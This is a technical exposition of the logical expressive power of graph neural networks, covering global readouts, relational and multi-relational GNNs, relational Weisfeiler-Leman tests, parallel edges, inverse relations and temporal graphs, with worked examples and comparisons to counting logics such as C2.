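Strict linear orders contain nodes with very many edges. Funk and Kojelis show that such nodes are essential for going beyond two-variable counting logic. On graphs of any size where no node has more than d neighbours, for some fixed d, the FO classifiers that ACR-GNNs capture are exactly those of GML with global counting. Molecules and road networks are typical examples of graphs with such a bound.

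The proof uses the previous section's result that the same match holds on all graphs if the aggregation over neighbours is bounded and the readout is arbitrary. That result extends the match that Cuenca Grau and colleagues proved for networks whose readout is also bounded. On graphs with at most d neighbours per node, every aggregation function is in effect d-bounded, because no vector can occur more than d times among a node's neighbours. GML with global counting can also express this limit, as "no node has at least d + 1 neighbours". So if a network captures a classifier on these graphs, a network with bounded aggregation captures the conjunction of that classifier and the degree limit on all graphs.

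For bounded aggregation, Funk and Kojelis start from Otto's game with L rounds and sets of at most c neighbours. Two nodes have the same type if the second player can avoid losing. An L-layer network with c-bounded aggregation classifies two nodes in different graphs the same way if they have the same type and every type occurs equally often in both graphs. An FO formula that such a network captures must therefore have the same truth value at both nodes.

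The remaining step is to show that the formula needs to count the nodes of each type only up to some limit. Otto's own method, which unravels a graph and adds copies, does not work here because it changes how many nodes of each type there are. Funk and Kojelis instead rearrange the edges and keep the nodes. They use two changes that no such network can detect:

- If v has an edge to w but not to w′, and the two are of the same type in the game with L − 1 rounds, the edge can move from w to w′.
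- If v already has edges to c nodes of one such type, it can get an edge to another node of that type.

Enough of these changes make the graphs so regular that the formula cannot distinguish two of them if each type occurs equally often in both, counting up to a large enough limit. This leaves only finitely many cases, and a formula of GML with global counting describes each one.

On arbitrary graphs, this logic is weaker than C2. For any c, take c + 2 nodes of one colour and join every pair except a and b. Every node has at least c neighbours, so all nodes satisfy the same formulas of GML with global counting whose thresholds are at most c. But the C2 formula "some node other than x is not adjacent to x" is true only at a and b. A network with exact sums can evaluate this formula by checking whether the number of nodes is greater than the number of x's neighbours plus 1 for x itself.

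With a limit on the number of neighbours, the subtraction has only finitely many cases. For example, if no node has more than two neighbours, "exactly three other nodes are not adjacent to x" means that x has no neighbours and the graph has four nodes, or x has one neighbour and the graph has five nodes, or x has two neighbours and the graph has six nodes. GML with global counting can express each of these cases, so it is as expressive as C2 on graphs with such a limit. Strict linear orders are no longer a counterexample, since an order in which no node has more than d outgoing edges has at most d + 1 nodes.

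### The logic still to be found

On arbitrary graphs, ACR-GNNs capture all C2 classifiers and some other FO classifiers, but not every FO classifier. For example, they cannot express "x lies on a triangle". In the graph of the triangle and the four-cycle, the readout is the same at every node, so it does not help distinguish the triangle's nodes from the four-cycle's.

No known logic describes exactly this class. Funk and Kojelis, in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout (Extended Summary)*, suggest starting from FO+C, an extension of FO with terms for counting, which Grohe used to give an upper bound for networks with sum readout. The logic would have to be a smaller part of FO+C, since FO+C contains all of FO. They also leave open the case of sum aggregation over neighbours with a bounded readout. For mean readout, they cite a 2026 result that, within FO,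 such networks exactly match GML extended with "some node anywhere satisfies φ", without global counting.

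## Relation types: one counting operator for each relation

A relational graph has finitely many nodes, a finite list R of relation names, and directed edges that each carry one of these names. In a graph about research, wrote(u,v) can mean that person u wrote paper v, and cites(u,v) that paper u cites paper v. If the nodes also have types, such as "person" and "paper", the graph is often called heterogeneous. Types work like node colours and need no new machinery. Chen and Wang (2023) start each node with a vector that has one entry per type, 1 if the node has the type and 0 if not (*Calibrate and Boost Logical Expressiveness of GNN Over Multi-Relational and Temporal Graphs*). A node may have several types or none. Relational databases also fit this format, and the usual encoding turns every row of a table into a node (ten Cate, Funk and colleagues, 2026, *Expressive Power of Deep Homomorphism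 Networks over Relational Databases*).

### One aggregation for each relation

If r(u,v) is an edge, let us call u an r-neighbour of v. An R-GNN aggregates over the r-neighbours separately for every relation r:

hᵢ(v) = COMᵢ( hᵢ₋₁(v), and for each r in R: AGGᵢ,ᵣ( hᵢ₋₁(u) for all r-neighbours u of v ) )

This is Chen and Wang's definition, except that they aggregate along outgoing edges. Huang, Ceylan and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Link Prediction via Relational Weisfeiler-Leman on Knowledge Graphs*, aggregate along incoming edges, as here. They apply a relation-specific message function to each neighbour's vector, then aggregate all the messages together. If the functions are arbitrary, the two definitions are equivalent, because a message can include the name of its relation.

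R-GCN, a widely used design from 2018, has one parameter matrix per relation:

hᵢ(v) = f( hᵢ₋₁(v)·Cᵢ + Σᵣ (sum of hᵢ₋₁(u) over the r-neighbours u of v)·Aᵢ,ᵣ + bᵢ )

The original R-GCN takes a mean over each relation's neighbours, but most of the theory concerns this version with sums.

CompGCN, from 2020, has a single matrix Aᵢ for all neighbours and represents each relation by a vector zᵢ,ᵣ:

hᵢ(v) = f( hᵢ₋₁(v)·Cᵢ + Σᵣ (sum of φ(hᵢ₋₁(u), zᵢ,ᵣ) over the r-neighbours u of v)·Aᵢ + bᵢ )

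The composition function φ merges two vectors and has no parameters of its own. Common choices are elementwise addition, elementwise multiplication and concatenation.

### The logic and its theorem

The logic that matches R-GNNs is GML with one counting operator for each relation. Its formulas use colours, "not", "and", and, for every r in R and every positive whole number N,

∃≥N y ( r(y,x) and φ(y) )

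which means "at least N r-neighbours of x satisfy φ". The description logic ALCQ has always allowed several relations, which it calls roles, so its concepts are the same formulas except that they count along outgoing edges.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of relations and colours, R-GNNs without a global readout capture an FO classifier if and only if it is equivalent to a formula of this logic. FO formulas here may use any relation name in place of E.

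In the construction of the network, only the rule for the quantifier changes. The new entry for "at least N r-neighbours satisfy φₖ" is

σ(sum of the entries k of the r-neighbours + 1 − N)

so the network puts the weight 1 in the matrix for r and 0 in the same place of every other relation's matrix.

The converse is simpler than on undirected graphs. The unravelling at v contains every walk that ends at v and follows the arrows, and each edge of the tree keeps its relation name and points towards the root. Each copy of a node in the tree therefore aggregates only over its children, whereas on undirected trees it would also count its parent. Huang and colleagues use the relational version of the WL test, described below, to show that two nodes with the same unravelling at every depth get the same vector from every R-GNN. The last step is Otto's theorem, which he proved for directed graphs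 with several relations, so it needs no adaptation to undirected edges.

The restriction to FO classifiers is still necessary. A simple layer can compute "x has more r₁-neighbours than r₂-neighbours", an example from Chen and Wang, but no C2 formula defines this property, just as none defines "more blue than red neighbours" on plain graphs. The restriction is unnecessary if no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours, as ten Cate and colleagues note for plain graphs.

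Each quantifier uses only one relation, so the logic can express "x has an author and a reviewer" but not "the same person is both author and reviewer of x". The next section discusses this limitation.

### A worked example

Consider a student s, a professor p and four papers a, b, c and d. The student wrote a and b, and the professor wrote b, c and d. Paper a cites d, paper b cites c and d, and paper d cites c. The classifier is "at least two papers with a student author cite x":

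ByStudent(x) := ∃y ( wrote(y,x) and Student(y) )

Noted(x) := ∃≥2 y ( cites(y,x) and ByStudent(y) )

The network has one entry each for Student, ByStudent and Noted. Each layer computes

( σ(own entry 1), σ(sum of entries 1 over the wrote-neighbours), σ(sum of entries 2 over the cites-neighbours − 1) )

| Node | wrote-neighbours | cites-neighbours | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
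| s | none | none | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| p | none | none | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| a | s | none | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| b | s, p | none | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| c | p | b, d | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| d | p | a, b | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

In layer 2, the last entry is σ(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 at d, because students wrote both papers that cite it. At c it is σ(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The network labels only d as true.

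The relation names are redundant in this graph. Only people write and only papers cite, so a plain network that aggregates over all incoming edges could determine the relation from the neighbour's colour. The names are needed when two relations join the same two node types, such as "wrote" and "reviewed".

### The relational WL test

The relational WL test extends the WL test by recording each neighbour's colour together with its relation. Two nodes of the same colour get different new colours if, for some relation r, they have different numbers of r-neighbours of some colour.

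Barcelo, Galkin and colleagues (2022), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Relational*, use this test to compare R-GCN and CompGCN. Neither design ever separates two nodes that the test colours the same. Whether a design separates every pair that the test colours differently depends on how it combines a neighbour's vector with the relation. They show this with a four-node graph, which we can picture as two papers v and w, a student and a professor. The student wrote v and reviewed w, and the professor wrote w and reviewed v.

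| Test | Recorded at v | Recorded at w |
|---|---|---|
| WL, ignoring relations | a student, a professor | a student, a professor |
| Weak relational WL | a student, a professor; one author, one reviewer | a student, a professor; one author, one reviewer |
| Relational WL | a student author, a professor as reviewer | a professor as author, a student reviewer |

The weak test in the middle row records the colours of all neighbours and the number of neighbours under each relation, but not which neighbour belongs to which relation. CompGCN matches this weak test if φ is addition or concatenation. With addition, for example, the neighbours of v contribute

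(sum of all neighbours' vectors)·A + Σᵣ (number of r-neighbours)·zᵣ·A

and the relations enter only through the second sum. At v and w, both sums are equal. Such a network therefore cannot capture "some student wrote x", which is true only at v.

R-GCN with sums and CompGCN with elementwise multiplication both match the full relational test if the initial vectors of different colours are linearly independent, as they are when each colour has its own entry. CompGCN also matches the test when it uses circular correlation as its composition function.

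#### Why this does not show that a formula is captured

For a graph with n nodes, Barcelo and colleagues multiply the vectors of neighbours under the i-th relation by nⁱ before adding them up, so the counts for the different relations become digits in base n. The base depends on the size of the graph, as in the proof for the plain WL test.

With "wrote" as the first relation and "reviewed" as the second, a student author in the four-node graph adds 4 to the student entry and a student reviewer adds 16. If a network kept these factors on larger graphs, it could not distinguish a paper with four student authors from one with a single student reviewer and no author. The initial vectors and matrix sizes in the proof also depend on the graph, so the result concerns only distinguishing power.

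Barcelo and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, for any R-GCN, some CompGCN with elementwise multiplication and twice as many layers computes the same vectors on every graph. Conversely, an R-GCN can reproduce any such CompGCN layer by layer by setting Aᵣ to the shared matrix with each row k multiplied by entry k of zᵣ.

### Which messages keep the counts apart

These results leave open how much relation-specific information a network needs to capture formulas. The following comparison covers three kinds of message from an r-neighbour with vector h, using the classifier "x has at least one author and at least one reviewer". It is derived from the layer formulas and does not appear in this form in any of these papers.

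With a matrix Aᵣ for each relation r, the message is h·Aᵣ. The number of authors and the number of reviewers go into different entries, as in the construction for the theorem. A second layer then computes the "and".

With elementwise multiplication, the message is h multiplied entry by entry by zᵣ. The network can keep the counts apart if it stores every entry once for each relation. A person then starts with (1,1), and the relation vectors are (1,0) for "wrote" and (0,1) for "reviewed". A paper with three authors and one reviewer receives

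3 × (1,0) + 1 × (0,1) = (3,1)

The CompGCN that reproduces an R-GCN uses this idea. Its extra layers only make the copies, so they are unnecessary if the initial vectors already contain the copies and every layer writes its results to all of them. A network for a single formula needs fewer copies of an entry, one for each relation under which the formula counts it.

With one scalar for each relation, the message is αᵣ·h. Suppose that all people have the same colour and no incoming edges, so they have the same vector in every layer. If the scalars for authors and reviewers are α and β, a paper with n authors and m reviewers receives α·n + β·m times this vector. With α = 1 and β = 10, one author and one reviewer give 11, but so do eleven authors without a reviewer. If the two papers start with the same colour and the scalars are the same in every layer, the papers always have equal vectors,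 so a network that classifies papers by whether they have a reviewer is wrong on one of them. Every pair of rational scalars has such a collision, and all floating-point numbers are rational.

Scalars with an irrational ratio, such as 1 and √2, avoid collisions, but they do not help a network with simple layers, truncated ReLU and a threshold test. As the number of authors grows, the sums for papers with no reviewer and papers with one reviewer keep alternating along the number line, but the network's output can switch between true and false only finitely many times as the sum increases.

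Letting the scalars differ from layer to layer avoids this difficulty. One layer can use the scalars 1 and 0 to mark the papers that have an author, the next can use 0 and 1 to mark those that have a reviewer, and a third can compute the "and" of the two marks. The same method works for any formula of the logic, with at most |R| times as many layers, where |R| is the number of relations.

| Message | Same relation parameters in all layers | Different parameters in each layer |
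|---|---|---|
| matrix for each relation | all formulas | all formulas |
| elementwise multiplication, duplicated entries | all formulas | all formulas |
| one scalar for each relation | not "an author and a reviewer" | all formulas, with more layers |

### The number of parameters

Using a separate matrix for each relation requires many parameters. If all vectors have d entries, an R-GCN layer has |R|·d² parameters for the neighbours, while a CompGCN layer has d² + |R|·d. Barcelo and colleagues trained both designs on AIFB, a graph that describes a research institute and has 45 relations but only 140 labelled training nodes. With d = 64, their two-layer R-GCN has 396,032 parameters and their CompGCN has 36,036. The R-GCN total matches 91 matrices in each layer, one for each relation, one for each relation in the opposite direction and one for the node's own vector.

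CompGCN loses part of its parameter saving if it has to reproduce an arbitrary R-GCN. The duplicated vectors have d·|R| entries, so the shared matrix has d·|R| rows and d columns, which is as many parameters as the R-GCN's separate matrices have in total. At equal width, CompGCN has fewer parameters than R-GCN but can express a smaller range of functions.

R-GCN can also save parameters by *basis decomposition*, in which every relation matrix is a weighted sum of a few shared basis matrices and only the weights are specific to each relation. With one basis matrix, this is the scalar case. More generally, suppose there are fewer basis matrices than relations, and the weights are rational and the same in all layers. Neighbours with identical vectors then affect a node only through one weighted sum of the relation counts per basis matrix. Since there are more counts than sums, some change to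 the counts leaves all the sums unchanged. The network therefore cannot capture "x has at least one r-neighbour for every relation r". Weights that vary between layers avoid this limit too, and R-GCN learns separate weights for each layer.

The theoretical differences were hard to see in the experiments of Barcelo and colleagues. R-GCN and CompGCN performed similarly on AIFB and on AM, a graph with 1.67 million nodes and 133 relations. Vectors with more than four entries did not improve accuracy on AIFB. CompGCN did about as well with addition as with multiplication. AIFB has only 36 test nodes, so a single error changes accuracy by almost three percentage points.

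The setup may also have hidden the weakness of addition. All nodes started with the same vector, so the weak test and the full relational test agree after one round, when both record only how many neighbours a node has under each relation. The tests can differ only from the second round on, so in the two-layer CompGCNs only the second layer could show a difference.

### Edge direction and inverse relations

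In the worked example, s and p have no incoming edges, so the network cannot determine what they wrote, however many layers it has. It therefore cannot express the classifier "x wrote at least two papers", although the two-variable formula ∃≥2 y wrote(x,y) does. The usual remedy is to add an edge r⁻(v,u) for every edge r(u,v), which doubles the number of relations. The classifier then becomes ∃≥2 y wrote⁻(y,x), which the construction handles like any other formula. The corresponding description logic is ALCQI, where the I stands for inverse roles.

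Huang and colleagues prove that inverse relations increase distinguishing power. In their example, v has an r₁-edge to u and v′ has an r₂-edge to u. Neither v nor v′ has an incoming edge, so a network that aggregates only over incoming edges cannot separate them if their initial vectors are equal. With inverse edges, v has an r₁⁻-neighbour and v′ has an r₂⁻-neighbour, so a network can separate them. Chen and Wang assume that R contains the inverse of every relation.

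The theorem covers classifiers on all graphs, including those whose r⁻-edges are not the reversed r-edges, so it does not settle the exact match for graphs with true inverses. On these graphs, the networks still capture every formula of the logic, but the converse needs a version of Otto's theorem for this smaller class. The undirected case raised the same issue. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau point out that modal logic is usually interpreted on directed graphs and that they treat an undirected graph as one with a symmetric edge relation, which equals its own inverse.

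Direction also matters when there is only one relation. If paper q cites paper p and there are no other nodes, a network that ignores direction gives both papers the same vector. *Weisfeiler and Leman Follow the Arrow of Time* (2025) describes a directed WL test that records the colours of incoming and outgoing neighbours separately. Networks with a suitable aggregation for each direction match this test, and both the networks and the test separate strictly more nodes than their undirected versions. The directed test is the relational WL test for one relation and its inverse.

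The original CompGCN uses separate weight matrices for incoming edges, outgoing edges and the node itself. When Barcelo and colleagues replaced these with a single matrix, accuracy fell significantly on both datasets. Using separate matrices made a clear difference in their experiments, unlike the choice of composition function.

#### Finding duplicate records

Companies that maintain large customer databases need to find records that refer to the same person. Ganesan (2026), in *A Tight Expressivity Hierarchy for GNN-Based Entity Resolution in Master Data Management*, represents each record as a node with edges to its attributes, such as an email address or a phone number. A record is a possible duplicate if another record of the same type shares an attribute with it through the same relation. For people and email addresses, the formula is

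Person(x) and ∃y ( hasEmail(x,y) and ∃≥2 z ( hasEmail(z,y) and Person(z) ) )

The threshold is 2 because x itself is one of the people with this address. Joining such formulas with "or" over all record types and relations covers every case, so the classifier can be written in GML with inverse relations.

Ganesan proves that a network can compute this classifier only if it sends information against the direction of the edges, and that two layers are then necessary and sufficient. The first layer counts the people who use each address, and the second passes the result to x through the inverse relation. Without the inverse relation, a record has no incoming edges, so its vector depends only on its own type.

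If two records must share at least two attributes, inverse relations are not enough. The network has to check that the same other record appears at both attributes, and Ganesan proves that no number of layers lets it do this unless it marks the node x it is classifying. With this mark, four layers suffice. These results assume that a record has at most one edge of each type to the same attribute.

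### A fixed list of relation names

Both the formulas and the networks assume a fixed list R of relations. A network trained on "wrote" and "cites" has no matrix or vector for "reviewed", so it can only ignore edges of that type. Similarly, the formula for "some edge leads to x" is the disjunction of ∃y r(y,x) over all r in R, and it becomes wrong when a new relation is added. Ten Cate and colleagues define a network over a schema, which is a finite set of relation symbols.

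Knowledge graph foundation models aim to predict missing edges in graphs with relations that did not occur in training. *How Expressive are Knowledge Graph Foundation Models?* (Huang, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expressive power of these models depends on the patterns, called motifs, from which they compute a representation of each relation. Most existing models use motifs that describe how pairs of relations interact. Richer motifs, for example with three relations, make the models more expressive, and they improved results on many datasets. *Flock* (2025) samples random walks through the graph and replaces the names of all nodes and relations with anonymous labels, so the model can learn only from their structural roles.

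A model whose answers do not depend on relation names cannot capture some of the formulas in this section. In the four-node graph, exchanging the names "wrote" and "reviewed" gives the same graph with v and w exchanged. A node classifier of this kind must therefore give v and w the same answer, so it cannot capture "some student wrote x". A model that predicts missing edges can avoid this particular symmetry, because its query specifies the relation to predict.

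## Several relations between the same two nodes

An R-GNN aggregates over each relation separately. If one node is both a p₁-neighbour and a p₂-neighbour of x, its vector enters both aggregations, and the results are the same as if two nodes with equal vectors had contributed one each. The simplest formula affected by this is

Both(x) := ∃y ( p₁(x,y) and p₂(x,y) )

Let p₁ mean "is married to" and p₂ mean "works with", so both relations are symmetric. Then Both is true at the people who work with their spouse. It is a C2 formula, but its quantifier has two relations in its guard, which the logic that matches R-GNNs does not allow.

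### Two graphs that no network separates

Chen and Wang prove that a global readout does not help either, so no R²-GNN (an R-GNN with a readout) captures Both. Their proof uses two graphs with the nodes a, b, c and d, all of one colour:

- In the *paired graph*, both relations hold between a and b, and both hold between c and d.
- In the *ring*, p₁ holds between a and b and between c and d, while p₂ holds between b and c and between d and a.

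Both is true at every node of the paired graph and at no node of the ring. But all eight nodes start with the same vector, and every node has exactly one p₁-neighbour and one p₂-neighbour. If all nodes have the vector h after some layer, the next layer therefore computes

COM( h, AGG₁ of {h}, AGG₂ of {h}, readout of {h, h, h, h} )

at each of them, and the eight vectors are equal again. For example, suppose each node starts with the number 1, and a layer adds up the node's own number, 2 times the p₁-neighbour's, 3 times the p₂-neighbour's and the sum over the whole graph. Every node in both graphs gets 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 after one layer and 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100 after two.

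The argument also holds if the eight nodes form one graph with four separate parts. On plain graphs, the WL test separates two nodes of the same graph whenever a C2 formula does. With parallel edges, the relational WL test can fail to separate two such nodes even when a C2 formula does.

With two relations, a node x divides the graph into five groups. An R²-GNN loses information because it has only four sums from which to determine how many nodes in each group satisfy a formula.

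| | Paired graph | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| x itself | 1 | 1 |
| nodes related to x by p₁ only | 0 | 1 |
| nodes related to x by p₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| nodes related to x by both | 1 | 0 |
| all other nodes | 2 | 1 |
| *Sums:* own entry, p₁-neighbours, p₂-neighbours, readout | 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 4 |

With m relations there are 2ᵐ + 1 groups and m + 2 sums. These numbers are equal when m = 1, which is why the construction for plain graphs in the section on readouts works. When m = 2, an R²-GNN cannot count the nodes that are neighbours of x under at least one relation. For example, "at least two nodes are p₁-neighbours or p₂-neighbours of x" is true of every node in the ring and of no node in the paired graph.

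### Limits under which networks and C2 match

Chen and Wang compare R²-GNNs with C2 on four classes of graphs:

| Graphs | Result |
|---|---|
| all relational graphs | neither includes the other |
| at most one relation between any two nodes | R²-GNNs capture all of C2 and more |
| at most N nodes | C2 defines every classifier of an R²-GNN and more |
| both limits | the same classifiers |

In the first row, R²-GNNs cannot express Both, and C2 cannot express "more p₁-neighbours than p₂-neighbours". C2 is not the larger class even among FO classifiers, because networks with a readout can recognise strict linear orders and C2 cannot.

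The proof for the second row rewrites every C2 formula so that each quantifier has the form "at least n nodes y satisfy φ(y) and have exactly the relations in S to x", for some set S of relations. The threshold can be divided among the sets S, just as it can be divided among the three parts of a plain graph. For example, "at least two nodes are p₁-neighbours or p₂-neighbours of x" involves the sets {p₁}, {p₂} and {p₁, p₂}, and there are six ways to divide 2 among them. If no pair of nodes has more than one relation, the set {p₁, p₂} never occurs, which leaves three cases: two p₁-neighbours, two p₂-neighbours, or one of each.

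A simple layer can then evaluate each quantifier. If S contains one relation, the rule is the same as in an R-GNN. If S is empty, the layer has to count the nodes unrelated to x, so it subtracts x's own entry and the sums over all relations from the readout. (Chen and Wang treat equality as one more relation, which takes care of x's own entry.) With parallel edges the result is wrong, because the layer subtracts the same neighbour once for each relation. In the paired graph it gives 4 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 1, although every node has two unrelated nodes.

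The proof for the third row again joins the formulas of finitely many node types with "or". There are finitely many types because no node can meet a threshold above N in a graph with at most N nodes. On graphs with at most four nodes, for instance, "more p₁-neighbours than p₂-neighbours" means that for some k from 1 to 3, there are at least k p₁-neighbours but not at least k p₂-neighbours.

The formula from this proof has quantifier depth at most L, but it may be enormous. Chen and Wang bound its size by 2^(2f(L)), where

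f(L) = 2^(2^(2(N+1)·f(L−1)))

For graphs with up to ten nodes, one colour and one relation, f(0) is about 66 million, and f(1) is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of about 1.4 billion. The paper describes the bound as rather loose.

### A transformation that gives each pair its own nodes

Chen and Wang remove the limit on parallel edges by changing the input graph. For every two nodes a and b with at least one relation between them, their transformation adds two nodes, ab and ba. A new relation aux1 connects ab to a and ba to b, and another new relation aux2 connects ab to ba. All relations between a and b move to the new nodes, so p₁(a,b) becomes p₁(ab,ba). The original nodes also get an extra colour, "primal". If each undirected edge counts once, the two example graphs change as follows:

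| | Paired graph | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| connected pairs | 2 | 4 |
| nodes before | 4 | 4 |
| new nodes | 4 | 8 |
| edges before, which move to the new nodes | 4 | 4 |
| new aux1 edges | 4 | 8 |
| new aux2 edges | 2 | 4 |
| nodes and edges after | 8 and 10 | 12 and 16 |

A graph with k connected pairs of nodes gains 2k nodes and 3k edges. Since k is at most the number of edges, time and storage grow linearly with the size of the graph.

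After the transformation, two layers suffice for Both, without a readout. The first computes

σ(number of p₁-neighbours + number of p₂-neighbours − 1)

In the paired graph, this is σ(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 at ab, ba, cd and dc. In the ring, every new node has an edge of only one of the two relations and gets σ(1 − 1) = 0. The second layer sums these values over the aux1-neighbours, so each original node gets 1 in the paired graph and 0 in the ring.

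The same idea works for every C2 formula on every relational graph. The condition "exactly the relations in S hold between x and y" involves two nodes of the original graph, but only the node xy after the transformation. That node must have an r-neighbour for each r in S and for no other relation of the original graph. Information about y itself reaches x along the path y–yx–xy–x, which takes three layers. To count the nodes unrelated to x, the network subtracts each neighbour once, however many relations it has to x. In the paired graph this gives the correct number, 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. Chen and Wang also show that a network on the transformed graph can reproduce any R²-GNN on the original graph, using three layers for each original layer and restricting the readout to primal nodes.

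The transformation does not make C2 more expressive. An R²-GNN stores vectors only for single nodes, and the transformation gives it vectors for pairs. C2 formulas with two free variables already describe pairs, and a C2 formula can already test several relations between x and y at once inside a quantifier. A C2 formula about the new node ab therefore translates into a formula φ(x,y) about the original graph, where x stands for a and y for b. Moving along aux2 swaps x and y, and moving along aux1 from ab to a leaves a formula about x alone.

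Counting new nodes means counting ordered pairs, which C2 can do with two variables. For example, "at least two ordered pairs (x,y) satisfy φ" means that some node x has at least two partners y, or that at least two nodes x have at least one partner each. Chen and Wang write out this proof for graphs of bounded size and state that the result holds in general. R²-GNNs with the transformation therefore express exactly the C2 classifiers on graphs of bounded size, but they express more on the class of all graphs because they can still compare counts.

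### Two remedies without new nodes

The normal form with sets of relations suggests two other remedies. Both follow from Chen and Wang's proofs, although Chen and Wang do not present them as alternatives to the transformation.

One way to handle parallel edges is to replace the relations with labels for sets of relations. For p₁ and p₂ there are three labels, {p₁}, {p₂} and {p₁, p₂}, and every connected pair of nodes gets exactly one. The new graph has no parallel edges, so R²-GNNs capture all of C2 on it. In the formulas, p₁(x,y) becomes "the label {p₁} or the label {p₁, p₂} holds between x and y", which needs no extra variables or quantifiers. The graph keeps its nodes, and one layer still corresponds to one step.

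The drawback is the number of labels, which can be up to 2ᵐ − 1 for m relations. The AIFB graph from the previous section has 45 relations and therefore about 35 trillion possible labels. It has 29,043 edges, so at most that many labels can occur in it, but a network that learned only these could not handle a new combination of relations.

The other remedy is to let each neighbour send a single message that depends on all its relations to the receiver. Let e be a vector with one entry for each relation, 1 if the relation holds between u and x and 0 if not. For Both, the message from u to x can be σ(e₁ + e₂ − 1), and x adds up the messages. To count the nodes that satisfy φₖ and have exactly the relations in S to x, the message is

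σ( entry k of u + sum of e over S − sum of e outside S − number of relations in S )

This is 1 if u meets all the conditions and 0 otherwise.

The function σ has to act on each message before the sum. Suppose a network adds up linear messages h·A + e·B. Take two rings of four nodes, where the edges alternate between {p₁, p₂} and {p₃} in one ring and between {p₁, p₃} and {p₂} in the other. Every node in either ring has two neighbours, and each relation holds on exactly one of its two edges, so the node receives 2·h·A + (1,1,1)·B. All nodes therefore have equal vectors in every layer, although Both is true at every node of one ring and at no node of the other.

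| Remedy | Graph | Layers per step | Cost in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformation | 2 new nodes and 3 new edges per connected pair | 3 | 2 extra relations |
| one label per set | one edge per connected pair | 1 | up to 2ᵐ − 1 relations |
| messages with the whole set | one edge per connected pair | 1 | a non-linear message function with m extra inputs |

### A directed edge and its inverse

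Even a single relation can produce parallel edges if it is directed. A network that aggregates over incoming and outgoing edges separately in effect uses two relations, p and its inverse p⁻, as in the previous section.

But then two edges in opposite directions between the same nodes are parallel edges. Let one graph consist of the two 2-cycles a→b→a and c→d→c, and the other of the directed 4-cycle a→b→c→d→a. Every node in both graphs has one incoming and one outgoing edge. If all nodes have the same colour, they get the same vector in every layer, with or without a readout. The C2 formula

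∃y ( E(x,y) and E(y,x) )

is true at every node of the 2-cycles and at no node of the 4-cycle. In a social network, it would find the users who follow someone who follows them back.

The directed ACR-GNNs of Hauke and Wałęga are of this kind, so unlike ACR-GNNs on undirected graphs, they do not capture all of C2, and neither class includes the other. Hauke and Wałęga's version of the WL test avoids the problem because it treats mutual, incoming-only and outgoing-only neighbours as separate groups. A network can do the same by using these three groups as its relations, which is the remedy with one label per set. If the input graphs contain no 2-cycles, p and p⁻ never hold between the same two nodes in the same order, and the original design already captures C2.

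### Repeated edges of the same relation

Real databases often contain several edges of the same relation between two nodes. Ganesan gives the example of a patient who visits the same provider three times. If nobody merges the claim records, the graph has three treatedBy edges between the patient and the provider.

Parallel edges cause errors in the two-layer network for finding duplicate records, because its first layer counts the records that use each attribute by counting incoming edges. If record u has two edges to one email address and record v has two edges to another, the records share no address. But each address has two incoming edges, just as it would if u and v both used both addresses. Without edge directions and relation names, the first graph is the paired graph and the second is the ring.

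Ganesan solves this with port numbers. Each sender to an address gets its own number, and parallel edges from the same sender carry the same number. With port numbers, reverse messages, and sum aggregation, two layers are again enough to find the duplicates. The idea also appears in *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* (2023), whose design is known as Multi-GNN.

However, the numbering is arbitrary, and the network's answer may depend on it. In *MEGA*, Bilgi and Atasu (2024) changed the port numbers at test time on a synthetic benchmark for detecting money laundering. The F1 score fell from 67.4 to 63.8 for one network with port numbers and from 75.8 to 61.7 for a graph transformer.

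Their own method needs no numbers. It combines all edges from the same neighbour into one vector and then aggregates these vectors over the neighbours. Suppose a bank account receives payments of 5 and 5 from one sender and 8 from another, so the largest total from one sender is 10. If the first sender instead pays 5 and the second pays 5 and 8, the largest total is 13. A network that aggregates all payments at once receives the amounts 5, 5 and 8 in both cases. Bilgi and Atasu prove that two-stage aggregation is strictly more expressive than one-stage aggregation when both use sums and averages of powers. The proof compares the functions that one aggregation step can compute and does not concern logical formulas.

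For Both, the first stage can add up the edge vectors of each neighbour and then compute σ(e₁ + e₂ − 1), so the method implements the remedy of whole-set messages. Unlike set labels, it also works for numerical edge data, such as amounts and dates.

Bilgi and Atasu tested whether the gains come from parallel edges. On a graph of 13.6 million Ethereum transactions, where the task is to find phishing accounts, two-stage aggregation raised the F1 score by 5.2 points over the same network with one stage. They then merged the parallel transactions between each pair of accounts into one, with the average amount and the earliest date, and the two-stage network scored 0.4 points lower than the one-stage network. In another test, they kept the payments to each account but assigned them to senders at random. This lowered the score on the money-laundering benchmark from 74.0 to 66.9, so the second stage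 helps only if the grouping is correct.

### Graphs that change over time

A temporal graph is a sequence of snapshots, such as one per month, with the same nodes but edges and colours that can change. Chen and Wang turn it into a single relational graph by making a separate copy of every relation and colour for each time. If a knows b in months 1 and 2, the new graph has the edges knows¹(a,b) and knows²(a,b). Any relation that holds between the same two nodes in more than one snapshot therefore produces parallel edges.

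The paired graph and the ring become two histories of who knows whom. In month 1 of both, a knows b and c knows d. In month 2, the same people know each other in the paired graph, while b knows c and d knows a in the ring. The classifier "x knows the same person in both months" is true at every node of the paired graph and at no node of the ring.

Sälzer, Wałęga and Lange (2025), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Temporal GNNs via Two-Dimensional Product Logics*, study three designs for temporal graphs and compare them with a logic that combines "some neighbour" with the operators "at the previous time" and "at some earlier time":

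- A *recursive* network runs the same GNN on each snapshot and adds each node's last vector to its new colours. These networks can express the whole logic.
- A *time-and-graph* network runs one GNN on the current colours and another on the previous vectors, then combines the two results at each node. It cannot express "some neighbour is red now and has a neighbour that was blue at the previous time", because neither GNN has both kinds of information.
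- A *global* network sends messages along the edges of all snapshots so far, together with the time difference. It cannot express "x was red at the previous time", since a node receives only its neighbours' past.

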